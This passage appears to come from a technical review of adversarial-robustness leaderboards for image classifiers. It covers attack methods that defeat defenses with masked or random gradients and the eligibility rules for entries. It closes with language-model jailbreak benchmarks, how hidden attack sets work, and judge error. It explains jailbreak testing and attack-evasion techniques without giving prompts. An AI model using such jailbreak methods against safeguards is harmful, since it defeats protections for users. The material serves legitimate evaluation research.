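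Clean accuracy showed no clear relation to average CR, but the top three models in the worst-case ranking had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. Dai and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness. The evidence is weak because it comes from three models, two of which share a training method. All three also scored well below a classifier that always gives the same answer, so they hardly show how much clean accuracy a model would lose by resisting the worst attack.

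Dai and colleagues planned to add new defenses to the leaderboard as they appeared. The MultiRobustBench website now has columns for computation and extra real data. Newer entries may have displaced some of the models in the table above, but Dai and colleagues' published analysis covers only the original 16, and Talluri still cited those results in 2026.

### Model size, training length and extra data

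The 16 entries differ in network size, training data and training length, so the rankings can't separate the effects of these factors. Dai and colleagues ran controlled tests on networks they trained themselves, with three runs for each setting. They used four kinds of training: LPIPS attacks at a distance of 0.5, ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, ℓ2 attacks at 0.5, and a random choice among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

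Among ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, the two smaller networks generally had higher average and worst-case CRs. With ℓ∞ training, ResNet-101 was much more accurate on clean images than the smaller networks but had a lower CR. Earlier research on single attacks had found that larger networks can be more robust, so a team that relied on those results might choose a network that is less robust to other attacks.

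Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack types they see in training. Their results for LPIPS training don't fit this explanation well. When they calculated worst-case CR separately for each attack type, the larger networks tended to do better on StAdv and ReColor, which they had not trained on, but did worse on the other types, including LPIPS itself. Overfitting to LPIPS attacks should have had the opposite effect. The larger LPIPS-trained networks were also less accurate on clean images, so the training settings may have suited them poorly.

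When a ResNet-18 was trained with LPIPS attacks for 200 passes through the data, its robustness to those attacks peaked after about 100 passes and then declined, while its robustness to most other types was highest at the end. A team that stops training when robustness to the training attack peaks would therefore stop too early for most other attacks.

To see why robustness to elastic attacks fell instead, Dai and colleagues added elastic attacks to the training, using either the elastic or the LPIPS attack, whichever gave the higher loss. The training curves hardly changed, so the absence of elastic attacks from the original training can't by itself explain the decline.

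To test the effect of extra data, the researchers added a million synthetic images to a ResNet-18's training set. Each batch had 150 original images and 350 synthetic ones.

| Training attacks | Effect on average CR | Effect on worst-case CR |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Higher | Little change |
| ℓ∞ | Higher | No significant change |
| ℓ2 | Higher | Lower |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Higher | Higher |

The extra images raised average CR in all four cases but worst-case CR in only one. With LPIPS training, they also significantly lowered worst-case CR on StAdv and ReColor attacks, a drop that is not visible in the overall average.

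The LPIPS-trained network that used synthetic images reached an average CR of 69.14, above the leaderboard's top score of 67.76. Dai and colleagues call this state of the art, but these tests used weaker ℓp attacks than the official ranking, so the network may not be better than the leader.

### Whether robustness to one attack predicts robustness to others

Sixteen models are too few to show how often rankings change when the attack changes. Li and colleagues tested 706 models. Of these, 396 were trained on ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 239 on ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and 56 on ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. The other 15 were trained in other ways. They took 187 of the models from RobustBench and other published work, and trained the rest themselves.

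They tested each model on its training attack and on six others. The OODRobustBench website lists these for CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255:

- A stronger ℓ∞ attack, at 12/255.
- An ℓ2 attack, at 0.5.
- PPGD and LPA, two methods of searching for harmful changes within an LPIPS distance.
- StAdv and ReColor, which MultiRobustBench also uses.

The score for new attacks is the plain average of the six accuracies. It uses no reference networks to correct for difficulty, and each attack is run at only one strength. PPGD and LPA, both LPIPS attacks, make up a third of the score, whereas LPIPS attacks make up only 11% of MultiRobustBench's average.

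On average, robust accuracy was lower under the six attacks than under the training attack, by 18 points for the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, 42 points for the ℓ2-trained models and 22 points for the ImageNet models. Some of the drop occurred because the attacks were harder, not just unfamiliar. For example, the stronger ℓ2 attack on the ℓ2-trained models was twice as strong as the one used in training.

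Li and colleagues then checked how well accuracy under the training attack predicted accuracy under each new one. They fitted a straight line to the models' scores and calculated R², which is 1 if all the points lie on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the variation.

For ℓp attacks with a different norm or strength, R² was above 0.7 in every group of models. A single-threat leaderboard is therefore a fairly good guide to robustness against other ℓp attacks. Accuracy under ReColor also correlated well with ℓp robustness. But for ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, R² was close to 0 for LPA and StAdv, so a model's place on an ℓ∞ leaderboard is almost useless for predicting its robustness against these two attacks.

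These correlations depend on which models the analysis includes. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker ℓ∞-trained models, R² fell for ReColor and for the different norm. The leaderboard's order is therefore less informative among the best models, which people are most likely to choose between. But removing the weaker ℓ2-trained models improved most of the correlations.

### The projected ceilings

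Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to predict how a model would do on new attacks if it resisted its training attack on every image. The line for ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models can be reconstructed from individual scores in their paper:

predicted accuracy under the six attacks ≈ 4.8 + 0.467 × accuracy under the training attack

A model with 50% accuracy under its training attack should score about 28% on the six others, and one with 70% should score about 37.5%. Each ten-point gain on the ℓ∞ leaderboard goes with a gain of fewer than five points on the new attacks. At 100%, the line gives about 52%, which matches the published ceiling.

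| Models | Projected ceiling under the six attacks | Highest score in the paper's list of leading models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 35% | 36.65% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 52% | 30.10% |

The word "ceiling" is too strong. The best ℓ2-trained model scores 36.65%, above its supposed limit of 35%, even though it still fails on 15% of images under its training attack. The likely reason, which Li and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper, is that the ℓ2 models they trained themselves follow a different line from the stronger published ones, so a single line fits neither group well.

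The ℓ∞ ceilings are also uncertain, because the best CIFAR-10 model has 70.7% accuracy under its training attack and nobody knows whether the trend continues to 100%. The line is still useful for describing current methods, because it shows that they have improved robustness much less against other attacks than against the one used in training.

The line also helps identify unusual defenses. Li and colleagues subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy and call the difference adversarial effective robustness. A positive value means the model does better on new attacks than others with the same leaderboard score. For example, the line predicts 30.0% for a model with 53.84% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. If the model scores 46.2%, its effective robustness is 16.2 points.

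This measure can help separate methods that score alike on an ℓ∞ leaderboard. One version of a vision transformer (a type of network that processes an image in patches) was trained with simple random cropping of the images, and another with a more varied method called TrivialAugment. The TrivialAugment version scored slightly lower on accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks (46.61% compared with 47.02%) but about three points higher on the six other attacks, which were new (30.40% compared with 27.36%).

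### The defense that moved from 70th to 3rd

The model with an effective robustness of 16.2 points uses hypersphere embedding (HE). It ranked 70th of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models under its training attack, but third in the overall ranking by Li and colleagues. The overall score is the average of two results:

- Accuracy on the original test images under the six new attacks.
- Accuracy under the training attack on changed datasets, such as newly collected photographs or images with fog, blur or noise.

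| Defense | Rank under training attack | Accuracy under training attack | Accuracy under six new attacks | Accuracy on changed datasets | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (large network) | 1 | 70.7% | 35.8% | 44.4% | 2 |
| AS | 2 | 69.5% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 1 |
| DyART | 10 | 64.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% | 6 |
| HAT | 22 | 60.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% | 57 |
| HE | 70 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 32.4% | 3 |
| Ordinary training (WRN-34-20) | 72 | 53.5% | 27.8% | 32.0% | 89 |

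HE rose in the ranking entirely because of the new attacks. On the changed datasets, it did about as well as the model two places below it in the original ranking, which has the same architecture and uses ordinary adversarial training.

HAT fell from 22nd to 57th for a different reason, mainly that it did poorly on noisy images. This model lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points. Three other versions of the method did not have this problem. The two ranks alone would not distinguish this problem from overfitting to ℓ∞ attacks.

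Changing the dataset generally alters the ranking less than changing the attack. For most dataset changes, robustness on the original images predicted robustness on the new ones with an R² above 0.9. Including dataset changes in the overall rank therefore brings that rank closer to the single-threat ranking. If only the new attacks counted, DyART would rank second instead of tenth among the ten models that lead under the ℓ∞ attack.

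*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) introduced hypersphere embedding (HE) as a simple addition to adversarial training that needs little extra computation. A network normally calculates each class score from a list of internal features and a list of weights for that class. HE rescales both lists to a fixed length, so the score depends only on the angle between them. During training, it also requires the angle for the correct class to be smaller than the others by a margin.

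Rescaling scores can cause trouble for PGD. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) tested a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, with and without HE, under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with HE |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.23% | 61.45% |
| PGD with a margin loss | 52.67% | 52.08% |
| Scale-invariant PGD | 52.24% | 51.57% |
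| AutoAttack | 50.06% | 49.86% |

HE seemed to add more than six points under ordinary PGD, but the gain disappeared under every stronger attack. AutoAttack results on other datasets were mixed, with a gain of 1.1 points on SVHN and a loss of 1.1 on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes the apparent gain to PGD's instability when a defense rescales its scores.

The retest is consistent with the ℓ∞ result by Li and colleagues, who found a difference of only 0.3 points between HE and ordinary training on the same architecture. They used MM5, a much stronger attack than PGD. MM5 gave accuracies within 0.16 points of AutoAttack's on average and ran about 32 times faster.

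The large gain on the new attacks is harder to trust. HE leads ordinary training by 18.3 points averaged over all six attacks. If the two models do equally well on the two ℓp attacks, HE must lead by an average of about 27 points on PPGD, LPA, StAdv and ReColor. These four attacks all rely on gradients, and Li and colleagues did not check the results with a gradient-free attack. The 2022 retest covered only ℓ∞ attacks, so we don't know whether HE resists the other four or just makes them harder to optimise. Third place is a reason to study HE further, but it isn't good evidence that HE works until someone tests this model against stronger versions of those four attacks.

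### Training on several of the test attacks

An obvious way to do well on a multi-attack leaderboard is to train on more of its attacks. Li and colleagues tested models trained on a mixture of ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor attacks, four of the six attack types in the test. Some were trained to minimise the average loss over the four attacks, some to minimise the highest loss, and some on one randomly chosen attack at a time.

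| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | Two new ℓp attacks | Four other attacks | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| ℓ∞ with variation regularization | 72.9% | 48.9% | 43.3% | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| Four attacks, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.6% | 29.8% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
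| Four attacks, random choice | 85.2% | 22.1% | 31.0% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Perceptual | 71.6% | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Perceptual with variation regularization | 72.5% | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% | 47.8% |

Training on four attacks with the average loss improved the six-attack average by only 2.6 points over ordinary ℓ∞ training. Perceptual training with variation regularization did far better, averaging 47.8% across the six attacks, although it would score 20 points below the ordinary ℓ∞-trained model on an ℓ∞ leaderboard.

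This is not a fair comparison of how well the defenses handle unforeseen attacks. Li and colleagues point out that some of the test attacks were not unforeseen for these models. The mixed models were trained on StAdv and ReColor, and the perceptual models were trained on LPIPS changes, which PPGD and LPA also use. The two models with ℓ∞ training are also smaller networks (ResNet-18) than the others (ResNet-50).

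But familiarity with LPIPS can't account for the whole 47.8%. A model's accuracy under attack normally can't exceed its clean accuracy, which is 72.5% here. Even if the model lost no accuracy under PPGD and LPA, it would need to average about 37.5% on StAdv and ReColor to reach 55.0% over the four attacks. It had not trained on StAdv or ReColor, and ordinary ℓ∞ training averaged only 19.1% over all four.

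The perceptual model with variation regularization ranks lower on MultiRobustBench, where several ℓp-trained models beat it on average CR. The six-attack average gives LPIPS attacks three times as much weight as MultiRobustBench does, and it includes no JPEG or elastic attacks. ℓp training also helps models resist JPEG attacks. Each benchmark's ranking therefore partly reflects how many of its attacks resemble those a model was trained on.

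Training on one kind of attack can help against another without the reverse being true. Wang and colleagues started with an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model and fine-tuned it on one attack at a time for three passes through the data. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most of their semantic attacks, which include artificial snow, fog and wood grain. But training on most of the semantic attacks reduced ℓp robustness. The changes in accuracy over all the pairs of attacks they compared added up to a net loss.

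In one extreme case reported by Li and colleagues, a model trained only on StAdv attacks had 0.1% accuracy under the usual ℓ∞ attack and averaged 7.4% on the six test attacks, even though StAdv was one of them. In two others, models trained on sequences of colour changes and other attacks averaged 15.5% and 17.5%, well below models with ordinary ℓ∞ training. Training on a wider range of attacks therefore doesn't necessarily give wider robustness, which also depends on how the attacks interact and how the training combines them.

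### Why the two studies disagree about model size

Dai and colleagues found that smaller networks generally had better CRs. Li and colleagues found that larger networks were more accurate under new attacks but had lower effective robustness. Effective robustness falls because larger networks gain a lot against the training attack, which raises the accuracy that the fitted line predicts for the new attacks. Their actual accuracy rises more slowly than this prediction.

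The models by Rebuffi and colleagues show how small the gain on new attacks can be:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy under training attack | Accuracy under six new attacks | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 60.88% | 33.63% | +0.36 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 64.33% | 34.12% | −0.76 |
| WRN-106-16 | 415 million | 64.82% | 33.90% | −1.22 |

The largest network scored 3.9 points higher than the smallest under the training attack but only 0.3 points higher under the others. Scale helped more on ImageNet. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, accuracy rose from 32.02% to 43.62% under the training attack and from 13.71% to 17.23% under the new attacks.

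Every network has the same reference accuracy for a given attack, so CR can affect only how much each attack counts in the average. CR alone therefore doesn't explain the disagreement.

The choice of attacks probably matters more. In the LPIPS tests by Dai and colleagues, the larger networks tended to do better on StAdv and ReColor, which make up a third of the attacks Li and colleagues used. The smaller networks did better on attacks such as elastic and JPEG, which Li and colleagues left out. Training also differed. Dai and colleagues trained every size with the same settings and only the original CIFAR-10 images, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues trained wider networks with more data. Large networks often need more data to show their advantage.

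In all of the studies, a larger network improves results more on a single-threat leaderboard than against other attacks. The studies differ only on whether the effect against other attacks is slightly positive or negative, which may well depend on the training method and the attacks.

More training data has a clearer benefit. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, synthetic images raised a large network's accuracy under its ℓ∞ training attack from 57.24% to 66.24%, and its accuracy under the six new attacks from 29.39% to 33.65%. Here too, the gain on new attacks was only about half as large as the gain on the training attack. Dai and colleagues also found higher average CRs with synthetic images.

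### How far robustness falls under the worst norm

Even without spatial or colour attacks, a single norm can give too favourable a picture. In 2026, Talluri tested ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with Auto-ART, a software framework that runs attacks under several norms. The experiment used three ℓ∞ attacks, two ℓ2 attacks and one ℓ1 attack. On average, robust accuracy changed as follows:

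| Comparison | Drop in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| From ℓ∞ alone to the average over norms | 12.3 points |
| From the average over norms to the worst norm | 11.2 points |
| From ℓ∞ alone to the worst norm | 23.5 points |

The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section shows that this is the drop from ℓ∞ alone. The gap between the average and the worst norm is less than half as large.

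The ten models average 63.6% under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ strength. With that as the starting point, about 40% remains under the worst norm. This is a serious loss, but much milder than the worst-case results on MultiRobustBench, where every model fell below random guessing. MultiRobustBench includes spatial attacks and much stronger ℓp attacks, and it tests a different set of models.

The size of the drop depends on the attack strengths Talluri chose. The ℓ1 attack did the most damage to all four models Talluri examined in detail, but a tighter ℓ1 limit would have weakened it, and the ℓ2 attack might then have done the most damage. Talluri tested ℓ1 strengths from 1 to 10 and ℓ∞ strengths from 0.01 to 0.3, but didn't explain how the results at different strengths combine into one figure per norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks were also older and weaker than AutoAttack's versions, so they may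 have missed some adversarial examples and understated the drop.

Talluri also reports a "competitiveness ratio" and a "stability constant", but calculates both differently from Dai and colleagues. In Auto-ART, the ratio is a model's average accuracy across norms divided by its own best accuracy under a single norm. A model with 20% accuracy under every norm would get a ratio of 1, while one with 70%, 60% and 50% would get 0.86, even though it is much more robust under all three.

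## Who may submit, and how entries are tested

RobustBench, MultiRobustBench and OODRobustBench accept only models that standard attacks can test properly. Croce and colleagues introduced three eligibility rules with RobustBench, and the other two leaderboards adopted them. A model must:

- have gradients with respect to the image that are generally not zero;
- give the same output whenever it receives the same image;
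- classify an image without running an optimization loop.

MultiRobustBench uses mostly white-box attacks, so Dai and colleagues warn that its scores may be wrong for a model that breaks one of the leaderboard's rules.

### Why breaking a rule makes attacks unreliable

Some defenses have zero gradients because they round the input. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.54 becomes 0.5, and so does one the attacker nudges to 0.541. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel by 0.02 to 0.56, a change within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, raises the rounded value by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6.

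In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, an attacker keeps the rounding when running the model but replaces it with a smoother function when calculating the gradient. The attacker has to find a suitable replacement for each defense, so Croce and colleagues consider the technique hard to standardize. Black-box attacks don't need gradients but are usually weaker.

Randomized defenses, such as those that add noise to each image, cause a different problem because an attack step that raises the loss under one random draw may not do so under the next. Suppose the slope of the loss for one pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then gives the right direction only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws raises this to 84%, but takes 100 times as much computation. This averaging, called Expectation over Transformation, is the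 usual remedy, though Croce and colleagues note that it isn't always enough.

The meaning of robust accuracy is also unclear for a randomized model. If the model classifies an altered image correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one misclassification. A lucky correct answer would also distort MultiRobustBench's binary search over attack strengths, as a missed adversarial example does.

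Defense-GAN has an optimization loop. Before classifying an image, it searches for the closest image that a generative network can produce, and it classifies that one instead. To calculate a gradient, the attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through the whole search. If the search takes 200 steps, a 100-step attack has to trace 20,000 search steps. The gradient may also shrink. If each search step shrinks it by 10%, less than a billionth remains after 200 steps. Attackers usually get around such defenses by designing loss functions by hand for each one.

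### From model to ranked entry

To submit a model to RobustBench, a team opens an issue (a public request) in the project's code repository and fills in a form. The team needs a public paper about its method, though a preprint is enough, and it has to share the trained model with the maintainers. Croce and colleagues provide a program that runs AutoAttack and saves the clean and robust accuracies in a file. The team adds the other details by hand:

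- the paper's title, authors, link and venue;
- the architecture, and whether training used additional data;
- the number of forward passes the model makes for each image;
- the robust accuracy that the paper reported.

The last item lets readers compare the original claim with the test result. In the example file, a paper by Rice and colleagues reported 58%, and AutoAttack gave 53.42%.

The maintainers then rerun the test themselves. This took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one graphics processor for the four models they timed. Repeating the test with four random seeds hardly changed the results, with standard deviations of at most 0.018 points.

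A team can share its model privately, and the entry then appears on the leaderboard but not in the Model Zoo. The maintainers may also temporarily accept an entry without the model if the team has run AutoAttack. They mark the entry as "unverified" and can remove it if the team never shares the model.

The procedure for MultiRobustBench is less clear. Its website invites new defenses and attacks and links to a separate page of instructions, but neither the front page nor the 2023 paper explains what a team must supply or who runs the attacks on a new submission.

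Dai and colleagues chose the original 16 models and ran the attacks themselves. At least 12 were already public. Three models used variation regularization, which several of the leaderboard's creators had developed, and one of those three leads the worst-case ranking. This isn't evidence of bias, and outsiders can download the models and check the results. But the paper doesn't describe an independent rerun like the one RobustBench does for its submissions.

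Li and colleagues also assembled the OODRobustBench collection themselves, including 103 models from RobustBench.

The two main leaderboards disclose different things about each entry:

| Information | RobustBench | MultiRobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Extra training data | Yes | Yes (real data only) |
| Attacks used in training | Usually the board's own attack | Percentage of test attacks seen |
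| Computation | Forward passes per image | PetaFLOPs (a count of arithmetic operations) |
| Robust accuracy the paper reported | Yes, in the entry's file | No |
| Lowest accuracy under any known attack | Yes | No |

A model trained on synthetic images can still have a cross under "extra data". The model in second place on MultiRobustBench's average ranking has one, although its description mentions a million synthetic training images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. RobustBench uses the same convention, with a note under the paper's title. Neither leaderboard has a field showing whether a team used results on the test attacks to choose its model.

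### How the maintainers correct inflated scores

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a valid attack that breaks more images brings the figure closer to the true value. Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a RobustBench entry can report it through a form for external evaluations, and the leaderboard then shows the lower figure. RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, partly because designers might otherwise fit their defenses to AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues would replace AutoAttack if another attack with no settings to tune consistently beat it across many models using similar compute.

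AutoAttack also gives a warning when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (just over 20 images on CIFAR-10) after the gradient-based attacks have finished. An attack without gradients shouldn't normally find much that the others missed, so such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading.

The idea for the warning came from k-winners-take-all, the defense by Xiao and colleagues described earlier. It was much weaker against Square Attack than its designers' results suggested. The method keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the gradient changes abruptly. But the gradient isn't generally zero, so the model satisfied the eligibility rules.

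MeanSparse, the add-on component described earlier, shows why corrections still matter. Six entries in RobustBench's model list use it. For each one, the list also includes an unmodified model with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy, probably the one the designers started from.

| Dataset and attack | Architecture | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.10% |
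| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 59.56% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 58.22% |

The designers presented MeanSparse as a way to improve robustness, but all six modified models have lower listed accuracies than the originals. The modified models may have faced more thorough attacks, so the lower accuracies don't prove that the component does harm. Across the leaderboard, researchers have more reason to attack famous or highly ranked entries, so an obscure one can keep an inflated score for longer.

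### Whether a multi-attack leaderboard can do the same

MultiRobustBench leaves Square Attack out of its ℓp tests, so it can't use RobustBench's warning. It doesn't use gradient-free attacks to test its other attack types either. A model with misleading gradients could therefore do well on all nine types, and nothing would alert the maintainers.

Adaptive testing would also take much more work. Each of the 16 original entries could need nine adaptive attacks, or 144 in total. A good way to get gradients through an unusual component should help with every attack type, but the attacker would still have to adjust the loss and step sizes for each one. Computation is another obstacle, since the standard test needs up to 450,000 single-image attacks per model, and giving each of them 30 random starts would raise that to 13.5 million.

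Partial corrections would still be useful. Suppose an adaptive spatial attack halves a model's competitiveness ratio from 60 to 30 at all 20 strengths of StAdv. The model's average ratio would fall by 3.3 points, more than the 2.3-point gap between first and second place in 2023. In the worst-case ranking, a single successful attack at one strength could be enough to change a model's place.

The maintainers would have to decide whether to retest the reference networks when a new attack appears. Suppose a defense has 30% accuracy under an attack and the reference has 60%, for a CR of 50. A new attack cuts the defense's accuracy to 24%, so its CR drops to 40. If the attack only exploits a quirk of that defense, the lower score is fair. But if the attack is stronger in general, it might also cut the reference's accuracy to 54%, and the correct CR would be 44.4. The maintainers would therefore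 need to retest the reference networks and every other entry against a generally stronger attack.

OODRobustBench has had some limited checking of this kind. Li and colleagues compared their main attack, MM5, with AutoAttack on the public RobustBench models. Two models scored slightly higher under MM5, so the researchers retested them with a stronger version of the attack and got results close to AutoAttack's. They could make this comparison because RobustBench had already published ℓp results for the same models. They had no comparable results for spatial, colour and perceptual attacks.

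The overall leader on OODRobustBench, a model called AS that combines a standard network with a robust one, is a good candidate for adaptive testing. Li and colleagues measured 69.5% accuracy under its ℓ∞ training attack, while RobustBench lists what appears to be the same model at 68.06%. Using the lower figure would still leave AS in second place under that attack. Its overall lead comes from an 11-point advantage over the next model under the six new attacks, and the ℓ∞ correction doesn't show how much of that advantage would survive adaptive versions of them.

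### What the rules leave out

The rules matter more on a multi-attack leaderboard than on RobustBench because some of the excluded defenses are meant to work against many kinds of attack. A purifier, for example, is designed to turn any altered image back into an ordinary one before it reaches the classifier. It doesn't need training on a particular attack, so in principle it could work against all nine types. The rules exclude many purifiers because they use randomness or an optimization loop.

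Detectors that abstain also don't fit, because RobustBench defines a classifier as a function that returns one score for each class, which leaves no way to refuse an image. Admitting detectors would require a different measure of success, since a detector that rejects every image is never fooled but is useless.

All 16 original models on MultiRobustBench rely on special training. Dai and colleagues write that every existing defense does worse than random guessing in the worst case, but their evidence covers only this kind of defense. The leaderboard can't show whether a purifier would do better or worse.

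Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could discourage research on the excluded methods, but they think reliable scores are more important than an open competition. They say they will relax the rules once someone develops a reliable standard test. Li and colleagues would accept such defenses if RobustBench did, so whether a purifier can enter OODRobustBench may depend on the RobustBench maintainers.

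The main argument for excluding these defenses is that their impressive results have often disappeared under better attacks. Li and colleagues name two examples, Defense-GAN and a set of randomized image transformations by Guo and colleagues. They describe such methods as robust to standard attacks but vulnerable to adaptive ones, though they don't give accuracies for either.

The clearest numbers on overrated robustness come from defenses that the rules allow. Xiao and colleagues' model scored 45 points lower in an adaptive test than originally claimed, even though standard attacks could calculate its gradients. In a milder and more recent case, AutoAttack overrates MeanSparse's top CIFAR-10 entry by about two points. If standard attacks can overrate eligible models, they are a poor basis for ranking models that are harder to attack. But these cases don't show how much robustness a modern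 purifier would lose, and generative models have improved a lot since Defense-GAN appeared in 2018.

Defenses with mathematical guarantees are a partial exception. Croce and colleagues are suspicious of rule-breaking methods unless they have concrete proofs, as randomized smoothing by Cohen and colleagues does. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The proof covers any attack, but only for ℓ2 changes up to a certain size, so it doesn't show that the model resists large spatial or colour changes.

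A leaderboard could also list the excluded defenses separately. MSU (2024), a benchmark from Moscow State University, does this for programs that score image quality. It covers more than 20 defenses, including purifiers, and puts the purification results on a leaderboard labelled "non-adaptive". A similar table on MultiRobustBench would show which purifiers do well across attack types under standard attacks. Those scores could be far too high, so the table would be more useful for choosing which purifiers to test with adaptive attacks than for comparing purifiers with the ranked models.

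## Leaderboards whose attacks are hidden or keep changing

MultiRobustBench tests every entry with the same nine published attack types, so a team can run the whole test before submitting. Other benchmarks keep their attacks secret or let outsiders add new ones. This choice affects what a team can learn about the test and whether scores from different years are comparable.

| Design | What a team knows before submitting | What it learns afterwards | Scores from different dates |
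|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | Every attack | Very little, since it could have run the test itself | Same test, but later teams have had longer to tune their models to it |
| Fixed hidden set | The general kinds of attack, and perhaps some examples | Its score, and sometimes the attacks | Comparable while the attacks stay secret and unchanged |
| Open set | Every attack published so far | Any new attack that broke its model | Hard to compare, because later models face different attacks |

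A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can fix either the attack methods or the attacked inputs. MultiRobustBench fixes the methods, which generate new images for each model. Storing attacked inputs and testing every model on the same ones takes less computation, but a developer could train a model to recognise those inputs without making it any more robust to new ones.

Most of the recent benchmarks with hidden or changing attacks test language models. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model's developers trained it not to give. A judge, often another language model, decides whether each answer is harmful. The share of safe answers, or safe rate, is the equivalent of robust accuracy.

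### Public sets: HarmBench and JailbreakBench

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a broad, standard test because earlier evaluations were hard to compare, and it reported results for 18 attack methods and 33 language models. It also used the test to develop a defense, a form of adversarial training for refusals, and reported the best robustness at the time against GCG, one of the 18 attacks. Other teams can develop defenses against the other 17 in the same way, but the score of a model tuned on all 18 would reveal little about its robustness to unforeseen attacks.

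*JailbreakBench* (2024) also publishes its attacks, but its list can grow. The maintainers accept any attack or defense, including adaptive attacks, and store the prompts so that others can reuse them. They plan to add new threat models, attacks and language models. A 2026 score on a longer list of attacks is therefore not directly comparable with a 2024 score. Anyone can still run the stored 2024 prompts on a 2026 model, but attackers wrote those prompts for older models, and newer ones may have been trained on them.

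### A hidden set: AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, keeps its choice of jailbreaks secret. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark, a draft, in *AILuminate Security*. They first measured how often each of 39 language models responded safely to 1,200 prompts from twelve hazard categories. Then they applied every attack to every prompt and tested the models again. Their results include a "Tactic 19", so there were at least 19 attacks, and each model faced at least 22,800 altered prompts.

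The models' average safe rate was 79.89% on the original prompts and 60.07% under attack. Goel and colleagues call the difference, about 19.8 points, the Resilience Gap. Every model scored lower under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade.

AILuminate counts all its attacks equally, although two did far more damage than the rest and the weakest had almost no effect. Adding more weak attacks would therefore raise every model's score. MultiRobustBench's average has a similar problem, but readers can see which attacks it includes, whereas on AILuminate they can't tell whether several of the attacks are near-duplicates. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) published a classification that puts each jailbreak into exactly one category, which should make it easier to cover the different kinds evenly.

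Goel and colleagues withhold the attacks, the papers they came from and the names of the models. Developers can still prepare for much of the test, because the original prompts are public, the attacks are widely known, and the draft uses only two of the three broad classes of attack in its published taxonomy. Keeping the selection of known attacks secret makes it harder to tune a model to the exact test, but it can't show how a model would handle an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

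The attacks also become less secret over time. Following normal practice in cybersecurity, Goel and colleagues privately describe them to the owners of the tested systems so that the owners can fix the weaknesses. An owner may then train its next model on attacks that newcomers have not seen. New attacks would restore the secrecy but make new scores less comparable with old ones.

Repeated submissions can leak information too. Suppose a team submits ten equally safe versions of a model, and chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A hidden test therefore needs a limit on submissions as well as secret attacks.

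The judge is another source of error. In a check on attack prompts, it passed 17.1% of the harmful answers and failed 29.7% of the safe ones. If t is the true safe rate, these error rates give:

reported safe rate = 0.703 × t + 0.171 × (1 − t)

A reported rate of 60.07% would then mean a true rate of about 81%. Goel and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it is rough because the check used only 921 items, which may not resemble the models' answers. The same error rates can't apply to the original prompts. With them, even a perfectly safe model would score only 70.3%, but the average was 79.89%. The judge almost certainly makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers, so part of the Resilience Gap may come from the judge instead of the models.

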